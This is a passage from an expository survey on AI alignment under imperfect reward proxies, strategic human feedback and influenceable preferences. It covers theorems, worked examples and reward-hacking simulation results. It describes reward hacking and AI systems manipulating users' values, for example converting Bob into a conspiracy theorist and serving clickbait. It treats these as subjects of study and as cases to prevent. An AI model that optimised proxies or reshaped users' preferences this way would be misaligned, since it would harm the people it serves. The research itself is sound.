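Suppose an official proposes plan N, which scores 9 on years of life and 8 on pain relief but achieves both by closing the only hospital in a remote district. Nobody asked citizens about access to hospitals, so no value function in the ministry's set includes it. Plan N therefore scores 8 + w. Maximin and minimax regret both pick it even if w could be anything from 0 to 1, and it passes the status-quo test at every w. Widening the interval for w can't help, because every value function in it ignores access.

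*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves an early general theorem about such omissions. A person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and the system's proxy includes only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

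Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, for a utility of 16. If the system optimises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first. If it shifts resources evenly, utility reaches 20 when all four attributes stand at 5. The proxy keeps rising until diversity and well-being reach zero, by which point utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value.

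The worst possible outcome depends on how far the attributes omitted from the proxy can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy, meaning one that omits some attributes, eventually pushes utility below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result holds if and only if no attribute can go to infinity while utility stays above a fixed level. The theorem extends to maximin over a finite set of incomplete proxies that all include the same attributes, because the minimum of several continuous, strictly increasing functions is also continuous and strictly increasing, and is therefore another incomplete proxy.

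They also describe two remedies. The reward function can refer to the whole state of the world, and so include an instruction to leave unmentioned attributes alone, or the person can revise the proxy as results come in. Someone who stopped the recommender and rewrote its objective once diversity had fallen to 5 could keep the utility of 20. They would have to notice the fall, which is easier for diversity than for something nobody has thought to measure.

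### Proxies that are nearly right

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that leave something out, but a proxy might mention everything and still be too simple. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), who credit Neth with this objection, study proxies that increase in every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, they prove that such a proxy can lead to an outcome with a human value of η or less exactly when some undominated outcome is worth that little to people. An outcome is undominated if no attribute can rise without another falling.

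Among the original four plans, A, B and M are undominated. If the ministry's weight is 0.2, a system that uses 0.9 still gives weight to both goods, but it picks A, which the ministry values at 2, below the status quo. An admissible set running from 0.2 to 0.9 avoids this mistake, because maximin then picks M, which is worth at least 5.2. Widening a set can therefore correct a wrong exchange rate between listed values but can't add a value missing from the list.

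Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that is exactly right almost everywhere. In their example, a system controls two railway switches. People score the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The proxy agrees on the first three but scores the crash at 1. They prove that if people rate no state as perfect, a single wrong state is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so a proxy could be right on more than 99.9999% of them and still lead to the crash. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test of agreement that allows some disagreement, however little, because its error can be confined to a narrow spike at the worst state.

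A designer might respond by protecting against every function that differs from the proxy in at most one state. If the system always brings about the same state, the worst function in this set scores that state at 0. This is true whichever state the system picks, so maximin cannot rank them. The system does better by picking at random among, say, ten states that the proxy scores at 0.9, because the average is still 0.81 if one of them is really worth 0. Cross and colleagues recommend systems of this type, called quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. If the crash is among the ten states, the system will still cause it one time in ten.

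These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, which rules out a worst-case guarantee, but they give little information about what training will produce. Cross and colleagues call the spiked proxy unnatural and note that estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training produces.

Marklund and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on consequentialist objectives, ask how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain. Their lower bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary objective get worse. The second is the reciprocal of the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome on request, because a proxy has to identify safe alternatives to outcomes that turn out to be unattainable. If, for example, the safety threshold is 0.5, the benchmark for arbitrary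 objectives is 0.01 and the chance is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so training would need at least that many comparisons.

That would take a lot of work but would be possible. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would be far larger for a system that runs a company's software, because even one outcome might take terabytes to describe. Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version assumes that values generalise perfectly within clusters of outcomes but not between them, which they concede is unlikely to hold exactly. If human values generalise more widely, the requirement could be much lower.

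### People whose answers define the set

Suppose five citizens hold weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and the ministry sets its interval at the average report plus or minus 0.1. Honest reports give an interval from 0.5 to 0.7, and maximin picks M. Each citizen at 0.7 values M at 5.7 and A at 7. If one of them reports 1.0 instead, the average rises to 0.66 and the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.76. The worst case of A is now 5.6 and that of M is 5.56, so maximin picks A. She gains 1.3 points, and the two citizens at 0.5 lose 0.5 points each. The five citizens' total is higher under A (30 points against 28), but one false report has removed the protection that the ministry used maximin to give those at the low end.

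*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that anyone who finds an average too low can raise it by overstating their own view. Others can respond by understating theirs. If one of the citizens at 0.5 now reports 0, the average falls to 0.56 and M wins again. The ministry can learn little about people's weights from reports chosen in this way.

Citizens still have an incentive to misreport if the ministry uses the full range of reports. If the true weights run from 0.1 to 0.36, maximin picks B, whose worst case is 5.12, compared with 5.1 for M. The citizen at 0.36 prefers M and can get it by reporting 0.7, which cuts B's worst case to 2.4. She gains 0.24 points and the citizen at 0.1 loses 2.1. Trimming extreme reports would limit such tactics, but it could also discard honest, unusual reports, because the ministry can't tell them from tactical ones.

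A median is harder to move. In the group of five, the median is 0.6 whether the citizen at 0.7 reports 0.7 or 1.0, so the ministry still chooses M. But the margin of 0.1 gives the citizen at 0.6 a reason to lie. She prefers A to M, and by reporting 0.7 she can raise the median to 0.7 and the bottom of the interval to 0.6, which is enough for the ministry to choose A. Without the margin, the ministry would choose the best plan at 0.6, which is A, and she would gain nothing by lying. The size of the set therefore affects whether people answer honestly.

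Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns a reward function from people's comparisons of its outputs, has the same weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites evidence that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks. That evidence concerns lying for money and does not show how many annotators would lie to steer a model.

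### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse labellers who answer comparisons as if they held a different reward function. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can do better by lying. In their example of a maximin method, Ann values only the first of two features and Ben values both equally, with a weight of 1/2 on each. One option offers 1/2 of each feature, and another offers 3/4 of the first and none of the second. With honest answers, maximin picks the balanced option, worth 1/2 to each labeller. If Ann pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the balanced option appears worthless to her, so maximin picks the other. Her true score rises to 3/4 and Ben's falls to 3/8.

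Methods that maximise average welfare can do much worse, because a single labeller can claim to care greatly about a feature that matters to nobody but that her favourite option happens to have. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which this reduces average welfare from near its maximum to near zero.

They also prove that, with k labellers and no restriction on their preferences, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a non-random voting rule nobody can manipulate either follows one fixed voter or has at most two possible outcomes. Suppose the rule follows one labeller out of ten. She scores her favourite at 1 and her second choice at 0.99, while the other nine score her favourite at 0 and her second choice at 1. The rule picks her favourite,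 which averages 0.1, although her second choice averages 0.999.

Choosing the voter at random doesn't improve the worst-case limit. With the five citizens, random dictatorship, one of the strategyproof rules that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies, would pick A three times in five and M twice in five. Nobody could gain by lying, but the ministry would give up its protection for the citizens at 0.5 most of the time.

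To get better results, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their three-step method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs.

1. It estimates each labeller's weights from her n comparisons and puts a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate.
2. It takes one point from each ellipsoid and finds the median weight on each feature. Repeating this for every combination of points gives a set of medians.
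3. It picks the policy with the best worst case over that set.

The most a labeller can gain by lying then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she supplies, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Her comparisons must be informative about every policy the system could adopt, because a lie might steer it towards any of them. With k labellers, the bound on lost welfare has one part that falls roughly as 1/√k and another that grows as k/√n. Even if ten labellers agree completely, each must supply about 100 times as many comparisons as a single labeller would for the same bound. The method may do better in practice than this bound.

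The restriction on available policies matters more than these rates. The method's guarantees require those policies to form a box, meaning that the system can set each feature high or low independently of the others. The health plans don't form a box. If they did, a plan with (10, 8) would be available, and every citizen who valued both goods would choose it. In a box, people's relative weights don't affect which policy they prefer, so they can disagree only about whether more of a feature is good or bad. The theorem therefore excludes the ministry's disputes over trade-offs.

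The proof also requires the median weight to approach the average as the number of labellers grows. That holds for symmetric distributions but can fail for others. If nine labellers in ten put a weight of +1 on a feature and the tenth puts −20 on it, the median is +1 and the average is −1.1, and recruiting more people in the same proportions won't close the gap. The method would then promote the feature, even though the minority strongly opposes it and average welfare would be higher with less of it.

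Payments can also encourage honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a scheme from auction theory that charges each participant for the loss her answers impose on the others. The scheme depends on measuring everyone's losses in money, and a ministry that charged citizens for influence would favour those who could afford it.

### Protections that remain

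The status-quo test protects honest citizens whatever other people report. A plan has to pass under every reported value function, so a false report can block a plan but can't force through one that an honest citizen rates below the status quo. If one citizen truthfully reports a weight of 0.2, no other reports can get A accepted. The weakness is that anyone can block every plan by claiming that they are all worse than the status quo.

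People also can't use their reports to shift limits that don't depend on them. If a law requires the ministry to account for every weight between 0.2 and 0.8, maximin picks M, and no survey answer can change that. People with a stake may lobby over the law instead, but they would have to do so before they knew every plan it would affect.

Neither protection helps against the optimiser, because plan N passes the status-quo test and wins under any such law. Restricting the search does help, even if nobody knows where the errors are. Choosing from 16 answers instead of 256 lowers Afrin and Shihab's bound by about 30%. Marklund and colleagues proved that the right limit on capability brings a benefit. Some proxy makes that benefit available, however little it reveals about people's values, provided that some of the best policies chosen in ignorance turn out better than others. But their proof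 doesn't show a designer how to find that limit.

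## Models of values that change and that the system changes

A citizen who lies about her weight changes only the ministry's record of it, but an AI system that advises her for years could change the weight itself. The system would then have made the interval built from her earlier answers out of date. Operations researchers can reply that they already handle unknown numbers that depend on the planner's decision.

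### Uncertainty sets that depend on the decision

*Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Feng, Feng and Zhang, 2020) describes two effects a decision can have on an unknown number. It can change which values are likely, or it can change when the planner learns the value. The paper's examples are a price cut, which can raise demand, and drilling, which reveals the size of an oil field. In a decision-dependent set, written U(x), the shape or size varies with the decision x. A planner can therefore improve the worst case either by preparing better for the values in the set or by shrinking the set.

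*Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) gives an example with a budget set. A driver wants the shortest route through a small road network. Any road may be up to 50% longer than listed, but the roads share a budget of Γ = 1, which is enough for only one of them to reach the full 50%. In the last column of the table, the planner may strengthen one road, so that it can be at most 10% longer than listed.

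| Route (lengths of its roads) | Listed length | Worst case, fixed set | Worst case, one road strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 64 | 95 | 127 | 113.8 |
| 15.3, 16, 64 | 95.3 | 127.3 | 108.1 |
| 15.3, 23, 20.6, 25.5, 13 | 97.4 | 110.15 | 109.15 |

With the fixed set, the five-road route is best. If the planner can strengthen the road of length 64, the three-road route becomes best, although its worst case was previously the longest. Nohadani and Sharma let the planner make this one improvement for free. According to *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020), paying to change a set makes sense only if it costs no more than the gain in the worst case is worth. Here the gain is 2.05 units of length, so the planner should pay no more than the value of that gain.

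Some uncertainty exists only if the planner makes a particular choice. Feng and colleagues consider three possible production units, whose capacities could fall short of their maximum by up to 35, 20 and 5. In one case, the cheapest robust plan is to build only the second and third. A fixed budget set limits the total shortfall to half of the maximum across all three units, which is 30, so the second unit can lose its full 20. The worst-case cost is then $465,000. But the planner doesn't build the first unit, so its possible shortfall is irrelevant. If the limit is based only on the two units that the planner builds, it drops to 12.5, and the worst-case cost falls to $450,000.

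Nohadani and Sharma prove that these sets can make a robust linear problem NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known, even when the set has flat faces and the problem would be easy if the set were fixed. Sometimes a planner can avoid this difficulty. *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of an unknown that lies between 0 and a decision x. The planner can rewrite it as x times an unknown fraction between 0 and 1, so that the uncertainty set no longer depends on the decision. Sets of probability distributions can also depend on the decision, as in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018).

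All this work uses one fixed measure of outcomes, such as route length or factory costs in dollars, whichever uncertainty set the planner brings about. Suppose a large customer offers the warehouse firm a contract that would keep w at 0.6 or above. The firm's interval would narrow from 0.5–0.7 to 0.6–0.7, the maximin choice would switch from M to A, and the best worst case would rise from 5.5 to 6. The contract is therefore worth up to half a point of service per order.

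Suppose a publicity campaign would persuade every citizen with a weight below 0.6 to adopt 0.6. The ministry's interval would narrow in the same way, and its best worst case would also rise by half a point. But a citizen who began at 0.5 would get A instead of M and, by her original weight, lose half a point, because A is worth 5 and M 5.5. A decision-dependent set can describe how the campaign changes the interval, but it doesn't determine whether the ministry should judge the result by her old weight or her new one.

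### A model with more than one evaluator

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model in which this choice is explicit. They call it a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states of the outside world;
- a set of cognitive states, written θ, each covering whatever affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
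- a set of actions open to the system;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

Each R_θ scores every action at every time, including times when the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent someone who objects now to being manipulated later, even if they would be happy about it then. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under all the reward functions that the system could bring about.

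In their main example, one person, Bob, has two possible cognitive states, his natural state and that of a conspiracy theorist. The system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

| Evaluator | Score for showing conspiracy theories | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
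| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

A designer might try to maximise Bob's approval at each moment, as judged by Bob as he is then. The first conspiracy theory then scores −100, because natural Bob is the judge, and each later one scores +100. Over two steps, influencing Bob totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Influencing Bob scores 110 points less than doing nothing on the first step and 90 more on each later step, so it is the better policy whenever the horizon (the number of steps the system plans for) exceeds two.

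One possible defense of this result is that natural Bob's objection would grow with the number of steps at stake if the conversion were really so bad. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to restore the incentive, natural Bob could respond, and the exchange could continue forever. The ministry faced the same difficulty with citizens who had no common unit, but here both parties are versions of Bob.

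### Why a bigger state does not settle the matter

An engineer who adds Bob's cognitive state to the description of the world still has to choose how the reward function uses it. The engineer may object that this is an ordinary decision process with a badly chosen state, and that a single reward function could take both the world and Bob's cognitive state as inputs. Carroll and colleagues consider two readings of this proposal. If the function scores each step by Bob's cognitive state at that step, the engineer has chosen momentary approval, which favours influence. If the function can use the cognitive state in some other way, the engineer has to specify that way.

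They also prove that any rule for scoring a whole history of events can become the reward in an ordinary decision process. The proof puts the entire history into the state and gives the score as a reward at the end. The designer still has to supply the rule.

A second example suggests that the mathematics alone can't supply one. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. When tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energetic, she scores them at +100 and −100. The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule that uses only these must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob.

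A fuller model might distinguish them, for example by recording that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could write down every such fact for a system that deals with millions of people on any subject. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose, so the examples prove that a rule can fail but do not show how often it would.

### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

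Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on Bob's case and several others. One of the other cases, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his AI assistant encourages him to become one, he will come to hate being a poet.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob, from his natural state | Derek, from his ambitious state |
|---|---|---|---|
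| Real-time reward | The current self's, at each step | Influence him (beyond two steps) | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The last self's, for all steps | Influence him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The first self's, for all steps | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those of the selves who would have existed without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
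| Constrained real-time reward | The current self's, but the system may not alter how the person changes | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The current self's, one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | That of one self the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the system could bring about | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

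Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should leave Derek alone, though a reader who ranks achievement above contentment could disagree. They label such verdicts as their own judgements. By those judgements, each objective either leads to objectionable influence in at least one example or makes the system so cautious that it can do little.

Under the myopic objective, a system plans only one step ahead, so it can't gain from converting Bob. But a recommender with this objective will choose clickbait, which pleases the user briefly and then leaves her disillusioned with everything it recommends. A longer horizon removes the incentive to choose clickbait but may create others. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, a bad choice from two to five, the best choice from six to fifteen, and a bad choice again from sixteen up. In another, influence is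 the best choice exactly when the horizon is odd.

The horizon is a poor substitute for a sizing rule because neither lengthening nor shortening it is reliably safer. By contrast, raising Γ can only enlarge a budget set, so it never removes a case the planner already guarded against.

### The status-quo test over every reachable self

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, includes the status-quo test. The admissible set contains every reachable reward function, meaning every function that the person would have some chance of holding at some time under at least one policy. For each reachable θ, the designer compares the expected total reward that R_θ gives to a policy over the whole period with the total it gives to inaction. A policy passes if its total is at least as high as inaction's under every reachable θ, and Carroll and colleagues call such a policy unambiguously desirable. ParetoUD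 then selects a passing policy that no other passing policy can improve on under one θ without doing worse under another.

Inaction always passes, since it ties with itself, but in Bob's case nothing else does. Each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, natural Bob's total falls by 110 compared with inaction, so showing him even one fails the test. Influenced Bob's total rises by 200 each time, but under this test one self's gain can't make up for another's loss.

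Maximin and minimax regret give different advice with the same set. The table applies them to a period of three steps.

| Steps with influence | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 | 600 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 | 400 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 | 220 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 | 330 |

Under maximin, the system influences Bob once, for a worst total of −100, and under minimax regret it influences him twice. Both rules count influenced Bob's values from the start, although he will exist only if the system creates him. Both also require the values of Bob's current and influenced selves to be measured in the same unit. The status-quo test doesn't require this, and it protects Bob as he is now without anyone having to declare his later self illegitimate.

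The test gives the same protection to tired Diana, so the trainer is never allowed to nudge her. Carroll and colleagues regard this caution as the test's main weakness, because in many settings only inaction passes. They suggest that a designer who gets that result should ask whether to build the system at all.

The set's size also depends on what the system can do. With weights from 0.5 to 0.7, plans A and M both pass the ministry's test. Suppose the ministry hands the decision to an adviser that could persuade some citizen that any change to the health service is wrong. Her new value function would rank the status quo first, and the set includes this function because one of the adviser's available policies would produce it. Plans A and M now fail, even if the adviser would never attempt the persuasion under either plan. A more capable system can bring about more cognitive states in people,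 so it must satisfy a larger set of value functions and may have fewer permitted plans.

A designer could borrow a remedy from the factory example, where Feng and colleagues stopped counting the shortfalls of units that nobody would build. The test would then judge each plan only by the value functions that would arise under that plan or under inaction. This would exclude the convinced opponent, so A and M would pass again. The test would still protect Bob, because natural Bob exists at the start under every policy.

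However, leaving out values that people will never hold removes well-informed objections along with artificial ones. Plan N scores well on both of the ministry's measures by closing the only hospital in a remote district. Suppose the residents would value access to a hospital only after someone told them how it affects survival. Neither plan N nor inaction involves telling them, so no function in the smaller set penalizes the closure. The full reachable set includes the values the residents would hold if informed, so it rules out the plan.

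A policy that passes the test can also leave a person unhappy. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target. By making him anxious about dehydration, the system can raise his target to three, so that he drinks two. This policy passes because Charlie as he is now scores two units at 0 and one unit at −1, and anxious Charlie is also less disappointed by two units than by one. But anxious Charlie scores two units at −5, so Charlie's daily score, by the values he holds at the time, falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues concede that the example is implausible, but it shows that a person's possible selves can all agree that one policy beats another even though the person feels worse throughout.

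Applying the test to real people would require a list of the selves a system could bring about. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to compile one by learning reward functions from many people in different cognitive states and assuming that anyone in the same state evaluates things alike. The sample has to include every relevant state, but a new system might produce states that nobody has yet been in. The list would then omit the reward functions that most needed checking.

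### Values fixed at the start

Given these difficulties, a designer may prefer to record people's values once and ignore later changes. Carroll and colleagues show that the system can still have an incentive to change people. The assistant that serves Derek's initial ambition turns him into a poet who scores his life at −10 at every step, and it keeps encouraging him because his initial self would have wanted that. The policy would stay the same however unhappy he became, because the initial value function ignores his later unhappiness.

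Treating a person's recorded values as fixed can also trap the person in them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his values, the best policy under the initial function is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, the system will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for cases like this, where a system unnaturally keeps a person with a particular reward function. They adapted it from "value lock-in", which other writers use when discussing whole societies and advanced AI.

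They describe a milder case in a cooking game. A player enjoys delivering plates and has no interest in handling onions, but people in this model come to like whatever task they do. A robot that serves the player's initial tastes has a reason to stop him from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise his score, because he might then want to do it again. An outside observer might think the robot is just respecting his preferences.

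A set of functions recorded at the start is less rigid than a single function. If the law requires the ministry to protect citizens with any weight from 0.2 to 0.8, a citizen who moves from 0.5 to 0.7 stays protected. If she comes to care about hospital access, the set no longer covers what she values. The fixed range can also constrain the ministry long after any citizen has a weight near 0.2.

A set that contains every self the system could create may therefore permit only inaction, while one limited to people's current selves may hold them to values they would have left behind. The lorry's planner could correct a wrongly sized set by looking at past loads, but the system's designer first has to decide which changes in a person the set should reflect.

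### Drift, influence and re-estimation

People change their minds even without AI, so a designer needs a way to distinguish those changes from the ones the system causes. Carroll and colleagues define the natural reward evolution as the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states that would occur if the system always did nothing. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution. Under this definition, unplanned side effects also count as influence.

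If a system has no influence in this sense, the usual sizing methods can be adapted to drift. Suppose each citizen's weight moves by at most 0.02 a year, whatever the ministry does. With a survey every five years, an extra margin of 0.1 at each end of the interval will keep every surveyed citizen's weight inside it until the next survey. With a yearly survey, 0.02 is enough. The ministry still has to justify the figure of 0.02 a year, perhaps from earlier surveys, and a sudden event could make it too low.

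Re-estimation works differently when the system causes the change. Suppose an AI adviser raises the lowest weights from 0.5 by 0.02 a year, while the highest stay at 0.7. After three years the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.7, and maximin switches from M to A. The survey is accurate, and coverage is 100% both before and after because the interval always contains every citizen's weight. The ministry therefore cannot tell from coverage that the adviser has removed the views that kept maximin from choosing plan A.

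Carroll and colleagues consider a system that replans at every step using the person's current reward function. In their examples, this repairs some of the damage when people come to object to what the system has been doing. The assistant still pushes Derek into poetry, but it stops encouraging him once he is unhappy. The recommender still begins with clickbait, but it switches to news once the user is disillusioned. If the influence makes people approve of it, however, replanning continues the influence. When Bob is asked again after being influenced, he says that he wants more conspiracy theories, and the system supplies them.

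To detect the second kind, the ministry would need a comparison, such as withholding the adviser from some districts and seeing whether weights there stay at 0.5. The comparison would fail if people in different districts talked to one another, and it would be impossible once everyone used the adviser. It may also be unclear what counts as "doing nothing", because a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Later studies of deployed systems provide evidence about how large such effects are.

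Even a perfect measurement of influence would not show whether the influence was wrong. Tutors and therapists are useful because they change people, and the natural shifts objective gives up those benefits because it follows only the changes that would have happened anyway. The model also has no direct way to express what people think about how they change. Bob might accept becoming a conspiracy theorist through his own reading but object if a system had chosen that reading for him. His reward functions score the system's actions, not how he changes, and Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation.

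Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat alignment as a control problem in which a system's actions and the design of the interaction change both the world and the person's evaluations. The aim is to keep the path of the person's preferences over time coherent, based on good information, endorsed on reflection, within limits on manipulation, and compatible with the person's ability to act. They point out that societies already try to change some preferences, as when doctors help people stop smoking.

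They also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Hunger can change short-term wants within hours, while abstract values may shift between generations. If that is right, a single margin for drift would be too narrow for wants or needlessly wide for values, so a designer would have to set one for each layer. A system could also satisfy a person's short-term wants in ways that slowly change her commitments, and a survey of wants alone would miss this.

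Their approach would partly replace the question of how large the admissible set should be with the question of how much influence to allow. A cap on influence would resemble Γ, since both limit a total amount of movement. But the failure rate associated with Γ depends on errors being independent, and the steps by which a system changes a person are unlikely to be independent, because each step acts on someone the earlier steps helped to shape. The cap would also have to distinguish a therapist's influence from a manipulator's. The amount of change alone is not enough to do that, as Carroll and colleagues show with Bob and Diana, whose numbers are identical.

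## Simulation experiments that vary the size of a reward set

A designer who can't derive the right size for a reward set can try several sizes in a simulation where the true reward is known, and measure how well each one worked. Liu and colleagues did this for their sets of reward functions that share a correlation level r with the proxy. They trained policies at nine values of r on four simulated tasks and recorded how much true reward each policy earned.

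### From a penalty to a worst case

Their method builds on one that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan published in 2025. Laidlaw and co-authors define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and earning less true reward than the reference policy. Their remedy, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a system on the proxy but subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty depends on occupancy, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. For each action and situation, ORPO divides the new policy's share by the reference policy's share. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average squared distance of this ratio from 1, weighted by the reference policy's shares. The penalty is √χ² times the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so trusting the proxy less increases the penalty.

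For each policy, Liu and colleagues instead look for the worst reward function in the set. They get a formula for it with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation gives the same one.

1. Rescale the proxy and every candidate reward function so that each averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's behaviour. (This is variance normalisation, with the reference policy's behaviour in place of a menu of plans.)
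2. Call the rescaled proxy P. Every reward function in the set then equals rP + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z also averages 0, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with P.
3. Let m be the new policy's average of P and z its average of Z. The policy's score under that reward function is rm + √(1 − r²)z.
4. The set allows every such Z, so the worst case has the lowest possible z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is −√(χ² − m²).
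5. The policy's worst case is therefore rm − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

The language model that gives its three answers with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 illustrates the formula. Its proxy's correlation with true quality, r, is 0.88. Always giving the third answer earns the highest proxy score (m = 1.25), but χ² is 49 and the worst case is about −2.2. Always giving the first answer has an m of 0.97, a χ² of 1.04 and a worst case of 0.70. The best policy gives the first answer about 95.5% of the time and the third answer otherwise, which raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.88. In this example, the same mixture is best at every r up to about 0.999, so r affects only the size of the guaranteed gain.

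### What the guarantee requires

By Theorem 1 of the study, the new policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least the worst case in step 5, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The theorem holds if the true reward belongs to the set, which requires its correlation with the proxy to be exactly r, and if the new policy never takes an action in a situation where the reference policy never takes it. The correlation does not constrain the rewards for such actions, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily low.

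The reference policy has a worst case of exactly 0 at every r, because its m and χ² are both 0. An exact solution to the max-min problem therefore never has a negative worst case. Raising r increases the gain and shrinks the penalty, so a policy whose worst case is at least 0 at one level stays at or above 0 at every higher level. A designer who underestimates the correlation and solves the problem exactly therefore can't do worse than the reference policy, which makes setting r too low safer than setting it too high.

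Unlike a radius or a budget Γ, r also doesn't produce nested sets. A larger ball contains every smaller ball with the same centre, but a reward function has only one correlation with the proxy, so the sets for two different values of r have no members in common. The set at r = 0.4 doesn't contain the proxy, whose correlation with itself is 1.

### The simulated tasks

The policies trained only on the proxy. The researchers used the true reward afterwards to evaluate them.

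| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato: watering plants on a grid | Watered tomatoes, plus a large bonus at a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | An earlier policy with 10% random actions |
| Traffic: merging self-driving cars into human traffic | Speed, acceleration, gaps between vehicles | Commute time, acceleration, gaps between vehicles | An imitation of a standard model of drivers |
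| Pandemic: choosing lockdown levels | Infections, strictness, smoothness of changes | The same, plus political cost | An imitation of realistic and hand-written policies |
| Glucose: giving insulin to a simulated patient | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk from blood sugar | An imitation of a clinically tuned controller |
| Language model: answering prompts | A reward model with 70 million parameters | A reward model with 8 billion parameters | A model fine-tuned on example answers |

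The next table gives the true reward for the four tasks with results at every r. Higher is better, and an arrow marks each result that beats the reference policy.

| r in training | Tomato | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.96 | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 |
| 0.2 | 7.79 ↑ | −1,313 | −16.31 | −150.2 |
| 0.3 | 7.68 ↑ | −750 ↑ | −19.27 | −118.3 |
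| 0.4 | 8.24 ↑ | −733 ↑ | −19.21 | −113.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.38 ↑ | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 |
| 0.6 | 6.65 ↑ | −1,323 | −13.15 | −95.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | −1,399 | −11.01 ↑ | −51.7 ↑ |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | −1,359 | −11.20 ↑ | −33.3 ↑ |
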